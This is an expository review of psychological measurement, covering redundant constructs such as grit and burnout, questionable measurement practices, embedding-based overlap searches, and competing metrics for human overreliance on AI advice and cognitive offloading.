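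An online supplement to *A fragmented field* puts a number on the fragmentation with an index called Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all recorded uses that belongs to measure i. If researchers use four measures equally often, D is 4. If one measure makes up 97% of uses and the other three make up 1% each, D falls to about 1.2, because in practice the field has one measure. For psychology as a whole, D is 1,626, so use is as spread out as if researchers used 1,626 measures equally often. D is 919 for personality and social psychology, 671 for industrial and organizational psychology, 499 for health and clinical psychology, 429 for educational and developmental psychology, and only 132 for cognitive psychology.

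These figures show how scattered psychology's measures are, but not how many of its constructs are redundant. A science discovering new things to study would also add thousands of names, and a field could have a low D because everybody used the same bad test. To find out whether two constructs are redundant, researchers have to compare them.

### The case for a moratorium

In *Read my lips*, Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2026) think this problem is serious enough that industrial and organizational psychology, the study of people at work, should stop introducing constructs for a while. Citing Anvari and colleagues, they write that the number of constructs in their field has more than doubled since 2013. They also write that it has been the most fragmented of five subfields for over 20 years. This seems inconsistent with the supplement's figures, which put personality and social psychology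 well ahead, although those figures pool all years and are not adjusted for subfield size.

Much of their explanation concerns incentives. A paper that introduces a construct may collect hundreds or thousands of citations, which raise the journal's standing and help the authors win promotion. A researcher who shows that a well-known construct is redundant gets much less credit and may offend colleagues who built careers on it. A journal that published the original claim is also unlikely to publish the correction.

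Redundant constructs can also arise without self-interest. Researchers may mistake a known construct for a new one. Bowling and colleagues compare them to the palaeontologists who named a new dinosaur, *Dracorex hogwartsia*, and later learned that it was a young *Pachycephalosaurus*. Several teams may also have the same idea at once. Between 2000 and 2002, separate groups published papers on "abusive supervision", "workplace incivility" and "social undermining", and the questionnaires for all three include items about social isolation. Experts can also see distinctions that respondents do not. A specialist can distinguish a supervisor who considers the ethical consequences of decisions from one who holds employees to high ethical standards, but most employees probably answer both items based on whether they think their boss is a decent person.

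Bowling and colleagues think the proliferation of constructs can be useful. Personality researchers once studied "dependability", "prudence", "will to achieve" and many similar traits, and later merged them into conscientiousness, one of the five broad traits in the most widely accepted model of personality. Studying many narrow traits first helped them find out which ones belonged together. The construct of ostracism helped research on workplace aggression by drawing attention to people who harm a colleague by ignoring them. Bowling and colleagues add that new technology can justify a new construct, such as workers' fear that AI will replace them, a construct that researchers adapted from older work on job insecurity. But they complain that a mature field should by now have merged the constructs it could.

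The proposed moratorium would last until journals set criteria for new constructs. Authors would have to compare a proposed construct with a wide set of competing constructs, include outcomes, collect data at least twice, use several measures of each construct where possible, correct fully for measurement error, and repeat the result in other datasets.

The journal published nine commentaries, which the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology lists in its announcement *June 2026 IOP issue now available* (2026). The commentators disagree more about causes and remedies than about whether the problem exists. Joachim Hüffmeier, Stefan Krumm and Maie Stein blame journals and the publishing industry. Andrew Samo and Scott Highhouse argue that psychologists already have the information they need to refine constructs and should use it. *Measure proliferation as a compounding threat to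 our future* accepts the diagnosis and adds that an excess of measures makes the problem worse.

A moratorium would be hard to enforce because journals do not control where new constructs come from. "Quiet quitting" spread from a TikTok video in 2022, and researchers had published a scale for it by 2023. Some redundancy may also come from the questionnaires rather than the constructs. Popular scales for transformational leadership and charismatic leadership both include items on whether the leader has a vision of the future, so their scores would correlate even if the two styles were quite different. Rewriting the items might then achieve more than abolishing one of the constructs.

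Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) argue in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* that the growth in measures is a benefit. This argument has some merit, because Campbell and Fiske's test of validity requires at least two different methods for each construct. But the benefit depends on researchers comparing the measures with one another, which they can hardly do if they use a questionnaire once and then abandon it.

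### Grit and conscientiousness

Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced grit in 2007 as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. The idea became popular with schools and the public, but critics soon asked whether grit was different from conscientiousness, the tendency to be organized, reliable and hard-working. In 2017 Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms pooled 88 samples with almost 67,000 people and found a correlation of .84 between the two, which means they share about 71% of their variation (.84 squared). Flake and Fried cite this result as a possible case of jangle.

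Duckworth and colleagues themselves reported a high correlation between grit and conscientiousness in 2007, but they argued that grit differs in its emphasis on stamina over years. A conscientious person may be punctual, tidy and careful without caring about any one goal for long. The researchers also reported that grit predicted success beyond what IQ and conscientiousness predicted. Duckworth has since accepted that grit belongs to the conscientiousness family, but maintains that it has predictive power of its own.

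The evidence that grit predicts outcomes beyond conscientiousness is weaker than it looks because, as Westfall and Yarkoni showed, ordinary measurement error can make one of two such similar constructs seem to add something to the other. Credé and colleagues found that the perseverance half of the grit scale predicted academic performance even after they controlled for conscientiousness, which partly supports grit's defenders. But the half about consistency of interests, which is closest to what was supposed to be new about grit, was a considerably weaker predictor.

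In 2018, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues offered a different defence, arguing that the grit scale captures perseverance but not passion, and that performance depends on both. If they are right, the correlation of .84 shows that the scale is redundant, though grit as defined may not be. But if the scale never measured passion, the earlier findings that made grit famous were not about grit as defined either.

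On present evidence, a school that already measures conscientiousness has little reason to use the grit scale as well. It is still unclear whether a better measure of long-term passion would add anything.

### Burnout and depression

In Christina Maslach's standard account, burnout combines exhaustion, cynicism about one's work and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Whether burnout differs from depression matters to patients, since a doctor might treat burnout with changes to a patient's job and depression with therapy or medication.

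Two meta-analyses reached opposite conclusions about whether burnout is distinct from depression. In 2019, Panagiota Koutsimani and colleagues found a correlation of .52 between the two and concluded that they are different. In 2021, Renzo Bianchi and colleagues pooled 14 samples with 12,417 people, found a correlation of .80 between exhaustion and depressive symptoms, and concluded that burnout overlaps with depression to a problematic degree.

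These figures are easier to reconcile than the conclusions. Bianchi and colleagues corrected their .80 for unreliability, but Koutsimani and colleagues did not correct their .52. If the burnout and depression questionnaires each had a reliability of .85, correction would raise .52 to about .61. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the .80 is for exhaustion alone, the part of burnout that most resembles depression.

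Bianchi and colleagues also found that exhaustion was more closely related to depressive symptoms than to the other two parts of burnout. This is a more serious problem for burnout than the .80, because it suggests that its parts do not belong together. Researchers can coherently defend burnout as a formative construct, like socioeconomic status, whose parts need not correlate, but they can then no longer describe it as a single condition that causes exhaustion, cynicism and a lost sense of accomplishment.

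Maslach and her co-author Michael Leiter distinguish burnout from depression on other grounds. They see burnout as specific to work, whereas depression affects every part of life. The World Health Organization similarly classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. Sceptics can answer that this names the condition by its cause. A leg broken at work is an occupational injury, but the fracture may be no different from one suffered while skiing.

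Some of the overlap also comes from the questionnaires. Tiredness is a symptom of depression, so depression scales usually include items on it, and exhaustion scales include little else. Dropping the tiredness items from the depression scales would show how much of the .80 they account for, but would leave a less complete measure of depression.

Kirsi Ahola and Jari Hakanen followed Finnish dentists over time and found that burnout predicted later depressive symptoms and that depressive symptoms predicted later burnout. This result does not settle the dispute, because we would expect it if each condition caused the other, but also if the two questionnaires measured one lasting condition. In that case, either score would predict the other a few years later.

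### What a high correlation leaves open

Two different things can be almost perfectly correlated, so the high correlations that critics of grit and burnout cite do not by themselves show that either construct is redundant. Heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container raises its pressure in step with its temperature. The lengths of people's left and right legs also correlate almost perfectly, because the same genes and nutrition affect both. If a common cause correlated .92 with each of two constructs, it alone would produce a correlation of about .85 between them, slightly higher than the correlation between grit and conscientiousness.

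A high correlation also leaves more room for differences than most people expect. Suppose that constructs A and B correlate with each other, and that A correlates .30 with some outcome, such as exam results. The correlation between B and the outcome must then lie within these limits:

(r_AB × .30) ± √((1 − r_AB²) × (1 − .30²))

| Correlation between A and B | Possible correlation between B and the outcome |
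|---|---|
| .84 | −.27 to .77 |
| .91 | −.12 to .67 |
| .98 | .10 to .48 |

If A and B correlate at .84, as grit and conscientiousness do, B could in principle predict the outcome far better than A does, or even in the opposite direction. Real constructs will seldom be near the ends of these ranges, but researchers still need to check how each construct relates to other variables. So Le and colleagues' second finding, that satisfaction and commitment had similar links with positive and negative feelings, adds to the case for redundancy.

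Similar correlates are not enough to show that two constructs are redundant. Workplace bullying, incivility and interpersonal conflict have similar correlations with job satisfaction and wellbeing, which Bowling and colleagues count as evidence of redundancy. But a broken arm and a broken leg might also have similar correlations with sick leave and pain, even though they are different injuries.

The corrected correlation also depends on what researchers count as error. A person's answers reflect lasting attitudes but also the mood of the day, which psychologies call transient error. Alpha is calculated from a single session, so it counts mood as part of the attitude. Suppose employees' job satisfaction in January and their commitment in March correlate .66. If each scale has an alpha of .85, the corrected correlation is .78. If researchers instead measure reliability by correlating each scale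 with itself between January and March, and get .75 for both, the corrected correlation is .88. The higher figure is the better estimate if only mood changed between January and March. But if some employees came to like their jobs less, the correction treats a real change as error and makes the constructs look more alike than they are.

Method variance can also make distinct constructs look redundant. Bowling and colleagues recommend reducing it by collecting data from more than one source or by leaving time between questionnaires.

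Experiments that try to change each construct separately would provide the most useful further evidence. For burnout, researchers could lighten one group's workload and treat another group for depression without changing their jobs. If both interventions improved both burnout and depression scores, the result would be less informative, because it would be consistent with either a single condition or two conditions that cause each other.

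For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether two constructs are distinct. Bowling and colleagues observe that engineers can send people to the moon with Newton's theory of gravity, although Einstein's is more accurate. Similarly, an employer can ignore a real distinction between satisfaction and employee engagement if it would take the same steps to improve either. A claim that two constructs are distinct is therefore most useful when someone can name a decision that depends on it.

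### Questionable measurement practices

Disputes like these are hard to resolve partly because researchers often do not report how they measured things. Flake and Fried use the term "questionable measurement practices" for decisions that raise doubts about the validity of a study's measures, and so about its conclusions. Researchers may make such decisions out of ignorance, carelessness or an intention to mislead. Flake and Fried focus on transparency because without it readers cannot tell which was the cause.

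Researchers can turn questionnaire answers into scores in many ways. Ten items can produce 1,023 different totals, depending on which items a researcher includes. Two ten-item scales allow more than a million pairs of totals, and some pairs will correlate much less than others. A researcher who wanted a new construct to look distinct could choose a pair with a low correlation, and a reader who saw only that correlation could not tell. Aggression researchers have scored one laboratory task in more than 150 ways across 130 publications.

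Published papers often omit the details that would reveal such choices. Flake and Fried describe a review of 433 scales in articles published in 2014 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The articles gave no source for 40% of the scales, no number of items for 19% and no response format for 9%. Another review covered Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated earlier psychology experiments. The original researchers appeared to have improvised 34 of the project's 43 multi-item scales, and they gave no evidence that those 34 were valid.

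These habits make both fallacies more likely. There are at least 280 scales for depression, and one of the best known, the Hamilton scale, exists in versions with 6, 17, 21, 24 and 29 items. Two studies of "depression" may therefore measure different symptoms, and readers cannot tell if a paper omits which version it used. An improvised scale with a new name can also duplicate an old one without anyone noticing.

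Flake and Fried ask researchers to answer six questions in every paper: what the construct is, why they chose the measure, what exactly the measure was, how they calculated scores, whether they modified the measure, and whether they created it for the study. Full answers do not make a measure valid, since a researcher could describe a worthless scale in detail. But the answers would let others see that the scale was worthless, or test it against competing scales.

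### Searching for overlap with language models

Researchers cannot compare thousands of new constructs by giving people every questionnaire. In *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata propose using large language models to map the overlap among them. A language model can convert text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can then compare items, whole scales or construct names without recruiting participants.

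The similarity of two embeddings is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. This is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths, where an embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the method is the same with two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or .96, so they point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0.

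Two scales may be a case of jangle if they have different names but very similar items, and of jingle if they have the same name but dissimilar items. In earlier work on thousands of items, Wulff and Mata found that embeddings could predict how strongly scales correlate in real data, and used the embeddings to suggest simpler sets of constructs. They argue that progress also needs experts to deliberate together, and do not propose leaving the decisions to software.

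Comparing the embeddings of scale items is an easy way to find scales that may be redundant, and it is probably worth doing before anyone publishes a new scale. But similar wording is not evidence that two scales measure the same attribute. An item about feeling exhausted by work and one about feeling exhausted by life differ by a single word, and the dispute about burnout is about that difference. Two attributes also aren't necessarily separate because their items are worded differently. "I am assertive" and "I am confident" mean different things, but people who agree with one tend to agree with the other, perhaps because confidence makes people assertive. An embedding represents what the sentences mean and has no information about what causes a particular person to agree with them.

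Embeddings also cannot show how respondents understood an item. In Arias and colleagues' study of the invented word "gavagai", people interpreted the same sentences differently, but each sentence would have had only one embedding. Many measures also have no items to compare. The n-back and complex span tests both consist mostly of letters on a screen, and researchers learned that they measure different abilities only by collecting data from people who did both.

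## Overreliance on AI advice

Overreliance should be easier to measure than grit or burnout because it is a behavior researchers can observe. In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees an AI system's answer, and then gives a final answer. The design comes from research on human advice, in which a "judge" makes the decision and an "advisor" offers an opinion. But researchers calculate several different scores from the same answers, and these can lead to different conclusions about whether someone relied on the AI too much or too little.

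### Counting answers

In a hypothetical experiment, a user judges 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI that is right in 80 of them. In the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, the user's first answer is right in 10 and wrong in 10. The user switches to the AI's wrong answer in 6 of the 10 cases where the first answer was right. In the 10 cases where the first answer was wrong, it already matches the AI's, and the user keeps it.

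The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people end up agreeing with, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this measure does not separate people misled by the advice from people who were already wrong. In 10 of the 16 cases here, the AI only confirmed what the user already thought. They consider the difference ethically important. A doctor who drops a correct diagnosis because of an AI's advice is in a different position from one who would have got it wrong alone.

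Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. The user did so in 4 of 10 cases, so relative self-reliance is 40% and overreliance, which is one minus that figure, is 60%. Relative AI reliance is how often people give up a wrong answer when the advice is right. Suppose that in the 80 cases where the AI is right, the user's first answer is wrong in 30, and the user switches to the AI's answer in 18 of those. Relative AI reliance is then 60%.

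The switch fraction is cruder because it does not account for whether the advice was right. Campagner et al. (2026) give formulas for it and for the two relative measures, and the table describes these formulas in words.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong advice | final answers that match wrong advice / all cases of wrong advice | 16/20 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept despite wrong advice / right first answers that met wrong advice | 4/10 = 40% |
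| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers given up for right advice / wrong first answers that met right advice | 18/30 = 60% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer / all initial disagreements | 24/40 = 60% |

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, |final − first| / |advice − first|. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of .5.

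*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and finds no agreement on which of these measures to use. Thirteen studies reported a score called over-reliance, ten reported relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight the switch fraction. The review uses two definitions of over-reliance. One of its tables counts every final answer that matches wrong advice, which gives 80% in the example. Its appendix divides the number of right answers people gave up by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 6/40, or 15%. A third approach in the review, which looks at how far technology dominates its users, uses "beneficial over-reliance" for cases where people correct their own mistake after good advice. Schemmer and colleagues call this correct AI reliance.

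Relative self-reliance is the better measure of how often wrong advice changes people's minds, but it can miss the harm done when an AI agrees with a person's mistake. The person might have noticed the mistake on a second look, and the AI's agreement may remove the reason to look again. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell from the answers alone whether the person relied on the AI. A comparison group that gets no advice could help. If people in that group correct 3 of 10 wrong answers on a second look, and people whose AI agrees with their wrong answers correct none, the AI's agreement probably prevented 3 corrections.

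The relative measures also require participants to give an answer before they see the AI's advice, and participants were asked to do so in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review. People seldom write down an answer before they ask a chatbot. Committing to an answer may make them less willing to abandon it, so the results may understate how often people follow wrong advice in ordinary use.

Either relative measure can mislead on its own. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The examples may simply have made people more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

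A combined score can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet there was no sign that participants had become better at catching the AI's errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

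### The ideal user

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace these difficulties to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They argue that this definition leads to contradictions, and the invented user is an example. Out of 100 cases, the user's first answer was right in 60, the AI's advice in 80, and the user's final answer in 72. The user improved with the advice but still did worse than the AI, so they seem to have followed it too little. Yet 16 of their 28 final errors match wrong advice, so most of their errors count as overreliance under the usual definition.

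Guo and colleagues start from a person's reliance level, the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ first answer)

For the invented user this is 24/40, or 60%, the same as the switch fraction. The new element is a comparison with an ideal user, who sees the same cases and both answers, correctly judges which answer is more likely to be right, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. People overrely if their γ is higher than the ideal user's and underrely if it is lower.

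How often the ideal user would follow the AI depends on the available clues. If nothing in the cases reveals when the AI is wrong, the ideal user always follows it, because it is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. If the clues reveal every error, the ideal user follows it in only those 30, or 75%. The real user follows it in 60%, which is underreliance in both situations, although the simpler measures put overreliance at 60% or 80%. With weaker clues, the same user could be overrelying. Suppose the clues single out 18 disagreements that include all 10 of the AI's errors. The ideal user would reject the AI's answer in all 18 and follow it in the other 22, or 55%, which is less often than the real user does.

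The framework also separates following the AI too often or too seldom from following it in the wrong cases. It does this with a second benchmark, an ideal user who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

R is the ideal user's score, Rᵐ is the score of an ideal user with the real person's γ, and B is the real person's score. Δ is the gap between R and the better of the AI alone and the person alone. If the clues reveal every error, R is 90, Rᵐ is 84, B is 72 and Δ is 10. The reliance loss is then (90 − 84)/10 = 0.6 and the discrimination loss is (84 − 72)/10 = 1.2, so two-thirds of the shortfall comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. If there are no clues, the shortfall is 8 points, all of it from following the AI too rarely.

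The two losses may call for different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is could correct a poor reliance level, while better explanations or a stronger incentive to think might improve poor discrimination. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2024) at Northwestern University applied the benchmark to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues and found that over- and underreliance explained only a small part of the loss.

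But under this definition, if the clues reveal every error, someone who follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements has exactly the ideal reliance level, even if those 30 include all 10 of the AI's errors. Most people would probably call that overreliance, but the framework counts it only as a large discrimination loss. Researchers also have to estimate how informative the clues were, which is feasible in a controlled experiment but hard with someone's chat history.

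### Deferring to a better system, and being right by luck

Schemmer and colleagues discuss an older example in which a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%. If the machine's errors are random, so that nobody can spot them, the person does best by always following it. That person then accepts every wrong answer and gets the worst possible score on agreement with wrong advice. The phrase "following AI output when doing so is a mistake" is therefore ambiguous, because each wrong answer is a mistake even though the decision to follow the machine is not.

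Raees and Papangelis disagree. They accept that people who always follow a highly accurate system may perform well, but do not count this as appropriate reliance, because such people are "merely complying with the system". This objection is reasonable if the person's job is to catch errors, since a hospital gains nothing from a second reader who always agrees with the AI. But if the errors are undetectable, whoever assigned the job is at fault. The ideal user is the better standard for someone who only wants the right answer.

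The ideal user's choice also depends on the stakes. Suppose an AI says two drugs are safe together, and such answers are right 95% of the time. Following it could still be a mistake if the other 5% of combinations are dangerous and a pharmacist could check in a minute. In the usual counts, that error weighs the same as a wrong guess about a film review. Guo and colleagues weigh errors by their consequences, but their payoff leaves out the time people spend checking. A user who sensibly skips a ten-minute check on a trivial question may therefore fall short of the ideal under that payoff.

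Luck is a harder problem for measures based on outcomes. A person who copies a drug dose from a chatbot without reading the label may get the right dose. Measures of agreement with wrong advice exclude this case because the advice was right, and relative AI reliance may even count it as a success. Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining overreliance as relying on a language model and not achieving the desired outcome, which has the same weakness. Under that definition, the careless person relied appropriately, while someone who carefully checked good advice, followed it and got a bad outcome through bad luck overrelied.

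Comparing people with an ideal user avoids part of this problem, because it compares expected results over many cases, where luck tends to average out. For the same reason, it cannot show whether one particular decision was overreliance. Planting errors is a more direct test. If researchers put a wrong dose into a few answers and the person copies those too, the earlier success was probably luck. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest controlled studies like this that track whether people verify answers and how their reliance changes with the answers' correctness. They also note that high reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the usual scores look good.

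### Conversations without a right answer

Planted errors can measure overreliance only when the question has a right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the older measures fail for many uses of chatbots because they assume that a person accepts or rejects a single piece of advice. A chatbot may instead give arguments for both sides, and its influence may build up over twenty messages. If a user accepts its argument but not its recommendation, it is unclear whether the user relied on it. Personal and moral questions may also have no answer that everyone would accept as correct, a difficulty that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises too.

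Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring reliance in finer detail, for example by how much a user's draft changes after the chatbot's suggestions, or how closely each paragraph of the final text resembles the chatbot's. They also propose judging reliance by its results, perhaps weeks later, by checking whether the user reached their goal and whether their wellbeing suffered. Finally, they propose adding evidence about behaviour and experience, such as whether people click on sources, ask follow-up questions, feel confident in the answer or learn from the task.

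The detailed text measures are practical, but they can't distinguish overreliance from appropriate reliance, since a draft may change a great deal because the chatbot improved it. Results matter more to users, but they have many causes. Someone who leaves a job after asking a chatbot for advice and is unhappy a month later might have been unhappier if they had stayed. A randomized comparison with people who did not use the chatbot could estimate its average effect, but could not show whether any one person relied on it too much. Evidence that people checked an answer is useful for factual questions, but it is less clear what checking would mean for advice about a marriage.

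### Trust and reliance

Most researchers define reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Either can occur without the other. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a customer distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option available. Someone may also generally trust an adviser but reject a particular recommendation.

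Evidence about trust is therefore weak evidence about overreliance. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews two questionnaires on trust in automation, TIAS and its short form S-TIAS, and reports that their scores predict people's intention to rely on a system. People may not act on that intention, and if they do, relying on the system is not a mistake when the system is good. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A user may rate a system highly because it agrees with them, or may have to use a system they distrust.

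Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance. When people follow correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, some researchers call this "appropriate trust" and others call it "appropriate reliance", which is a case of jangle.

The distinction between trust and reliance makes sense, but a low correlation between a trust questionnaire and a behavioural measure of reliance would not confirm it, because the two measures also differ in method. Researchers would need to measure both trust and reliance by questionnaire and by behaviour, as in Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix. A behavioural measure of trust might be how much people would pay to have an AI's answer checked before they rely on it.

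### Disclaimers, attachment and habits

Some overreliance scores measure what a model's response contains rather than what people do with the advice. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on questions from real users. Its overreliance criterion is whether a response that gives guidance includes suitable disclaimers and refers the user to a professional. A response fails if it gives personal, high-stakes guidance without either. The average failure rate was 14.31%, the highest of the six criteria that the AI judge scored. The rate was 21.29% for questions that call for analysis or advice and 7.33% for factual ones.

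This score measures only the model's output, because it doesn't include any user's decision. Medical advice can pass or fail depending on whether it ends with "ask your doctor", regardless of whether it is correct. The criterion is also hard to apply. Two annotators reached a kappa of only .44 before they discussed their disagreements and .80 afterwards. The second figure doesn't show that two new annotators would agree independently. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that other frameworks might give more weight to users' autonomy than to disclaimers.

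Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, use the term much more broadly. They asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which experts rate anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. One of the risks was "overreliance and unsafe use", whose definition covers treating AI as human, trusting it, relying on it in a medical emergency, and "emotional or material dependence".

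That risk came 8th when experts chose their top concerns but only 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks outside experts' own field may be more prominent in their minds, or that the severity scale missed something they care about. Also, only experts in a risk rated its severity, while any expert could name it as a top concern. Another possible explanation is that the definition is so broad that some experts were thinking of a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis and others of a teenager attached to a chatbot, but the rankings don't distinguish between these problems.

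Ibrahim and colleagues define "overreliance" more narrowly, as failures of judgment in particular cases, and use "overdependence" for a lasting pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgment and learning. They treat emotional attachment as a form of overdependence, and think that overreliance and overdependence can reinforce each other but also occur separately. For example, a person might accept one disastrous answer on their first day with a chatbot, or consult a chatbot for every decision and never receive a wrong answer.

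Researchers can use questionnaires to study how people normally work with AI, which a one-hour experiment cannot capture. One by Hou and colleagues, which Verí describes, distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative reliance during problem solving.

Research on AI literacy, a related construct, suggests caution about self-reports. Verí pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores, and found a correlation of only .055 (95% confidence interval −.047 to .156). All three studies came from the same research programme, so the estimate may not hold elsewhere. It also may not apply to self-reports of reliance, because people may be better at describing their habits than at judging their competence.

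### What would justify one name

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire reports of how much they relied on an AI correlated .425 with how often they followed its recommendations. If the questionnaire had a reliability of .85 and the behavioural measure .60, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be about .60. This is moderate evidence that people can report how much they rely on AI, but not that they can report overreliance, because people who follow good advice also follow the AI often.

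To show that a questionnaire and a task both measure overreliance, researchers would need to correlate questionnaire scores with people's acceptance of wrong advice specifically. The corrected correlation should be high, perhaps .70 or more, and should hold across several kinds of task. If people who accept wrong medical advice are no more likely than others to accept wrong travel advice, overreliance may describe single decisions well but not a lasting trait, and a questionnaire about general habits would have little to measure.

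The scores would also have to differ from those for similar constructs. One is lack of skill. People who know little about a subject may accept wrong advice because they cannot recognize that it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise rely more on AI, particularly in complex tasks. Another is lack of effort, since people overrely less when a correct answer matters more to them. Most experiments in their review recruited online workers or other novices, who may have had little reason to care. Some people may also follow advice whatever its source. Giving participants the same wrong answers from a human adviser would show how much of the overreliance is specific to AI.

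WILDSEEK's score needs a different test because it describes a response, not a person. Researchers could show people the same advice with and without a disclaimer and count how often they switch answers. Suppose a disclaimer reduced the invented user's switches to wrong answers from 60% to 40% and left switches to right answers at 60%. Final accuracy would rise from 72% to 74%, which would be some evidence that missing disclaimers are a risk factor for overreliance. If both rates fell to 40%, accuracy would drop to 68%. The disclaimer would then have made the user more cautious but less accurate, even though the model would score better on the overreliance test.

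Even the better result would make a missing disclaimer a cause of overreliance, not a measure of it. Until researchers have such evidence, more specific names would be safer: "acceptance of wrong advice" for the experiments, "missing disclaimers" for WILDSEEK's criterion and "self-reported reliance" for the questionnaires.

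## Cognitive offloading, cognitive surrender, cognitive debt and deskilling

Most measures of overreliance count only cases where someone follows wrong advice, so they would record no problem when a person copies a correct answer from a chatbot. But if the task was meant as practice, that person may have learned nothing from it. Researchers have proposed several terms for this kind of harm. Some refer to an act during the task, some to a state of mind, and some to an ability that people later lack.

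### What each term refers to

In a 2016 review, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert defined cognitive offloading as physical action that changes what a task requires so that it takes less thought, such as writing down a phone number. Offloading can be useful because it frees attention for other things. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term "answer offloading" to mean asking an AI for the complete solution to a problem one is meant to be practising. Researchers who study help-seeking already called this "executive" help-seeking, as opposed to "instrumental" requests for just enough help to continue.

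Metacognitive laziness is closer to a state of mind. Yizhou Fan and colleagues use the term for when learners leave the planning and monitoring of their learning to an AI.

Deskilling is a later loss of ability. In the 1970s sociologists used the word for jobs that employers had broken up into simpler tasks, but writers on AI apply it to people. Maier and colleagues use it both for losing a skill and for never developing one, although a doctor whose work has got worse differs from a student who never learned fractions. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of loss from an observational study, in which experienced doctors found fewer adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in colonoscopies without AI after several months of working with it.

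Cognitive debt refers to both an effect during a task and a later one. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) followed 54 adults through three essay-writing sessions over four months. Those who used a language model were worse at quoting their own essays and showed weaker connectivity between brain regions while writing. The evidence for a later effect, which the word "debt" implies, comes from a further session in which only 18 volunteers switched conditions. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, point out that the results concern engagement with the task and do not establish permanent change in the brain.

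*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which defines cognitive surrender, gives the term more than one meaning. It describes surrender as a tendency to defer "judgment, effort, and responsibility" to an AI, as the act of adopting an answer with minimal scrutiny, and as a "broader disposition of epistemic dependence". An experiment could show that people adopt answers with minimal scrutiny without showing that they have the broader disposition.

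Other terms come mainly from theory. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes "autonomy surrender" as a gradual process in which people hand over more and more of their thinking without noticing until, past a threshold, they find it hard to work alone and eventually prefer not to. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses another term for a risk it attributes to AI products designed to remove all effort. Konigsberg's *Cognitive Sovereignty* names something people may lose, the capacity to remain the author of how they reach their beliefs.

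| Term | What it refers to | Closest existing terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive offloading | An act during the task | Use of an aid |
| Answer offloading | An act during the task | Executive help-seeking |
| Cognitive surrender | An act, a state of mind or a disposition | Automation bias, overreliance |
| Metacognitive laziness | A state of mind | Poor self-regulation |
| Cognitive debt | Low engagement, then a later loss | Offloading, deskilling |
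| Deskilling | A later loss, or a failure to learn | Skill decay |
| Autonomy surrender | A gradual process that ends in a loss | Automation complacency, skill decay |
| Cognitive sovereignty | A capacity that people may lose | Metacognition, source monitoring |

### New names for old problems

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mostly in fields such as aviation and medicine. Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias covers specific errors, such as following a wrong recommendation or missing a problem the system failed to flag, whereas people who surrender stop deliberating altogether.

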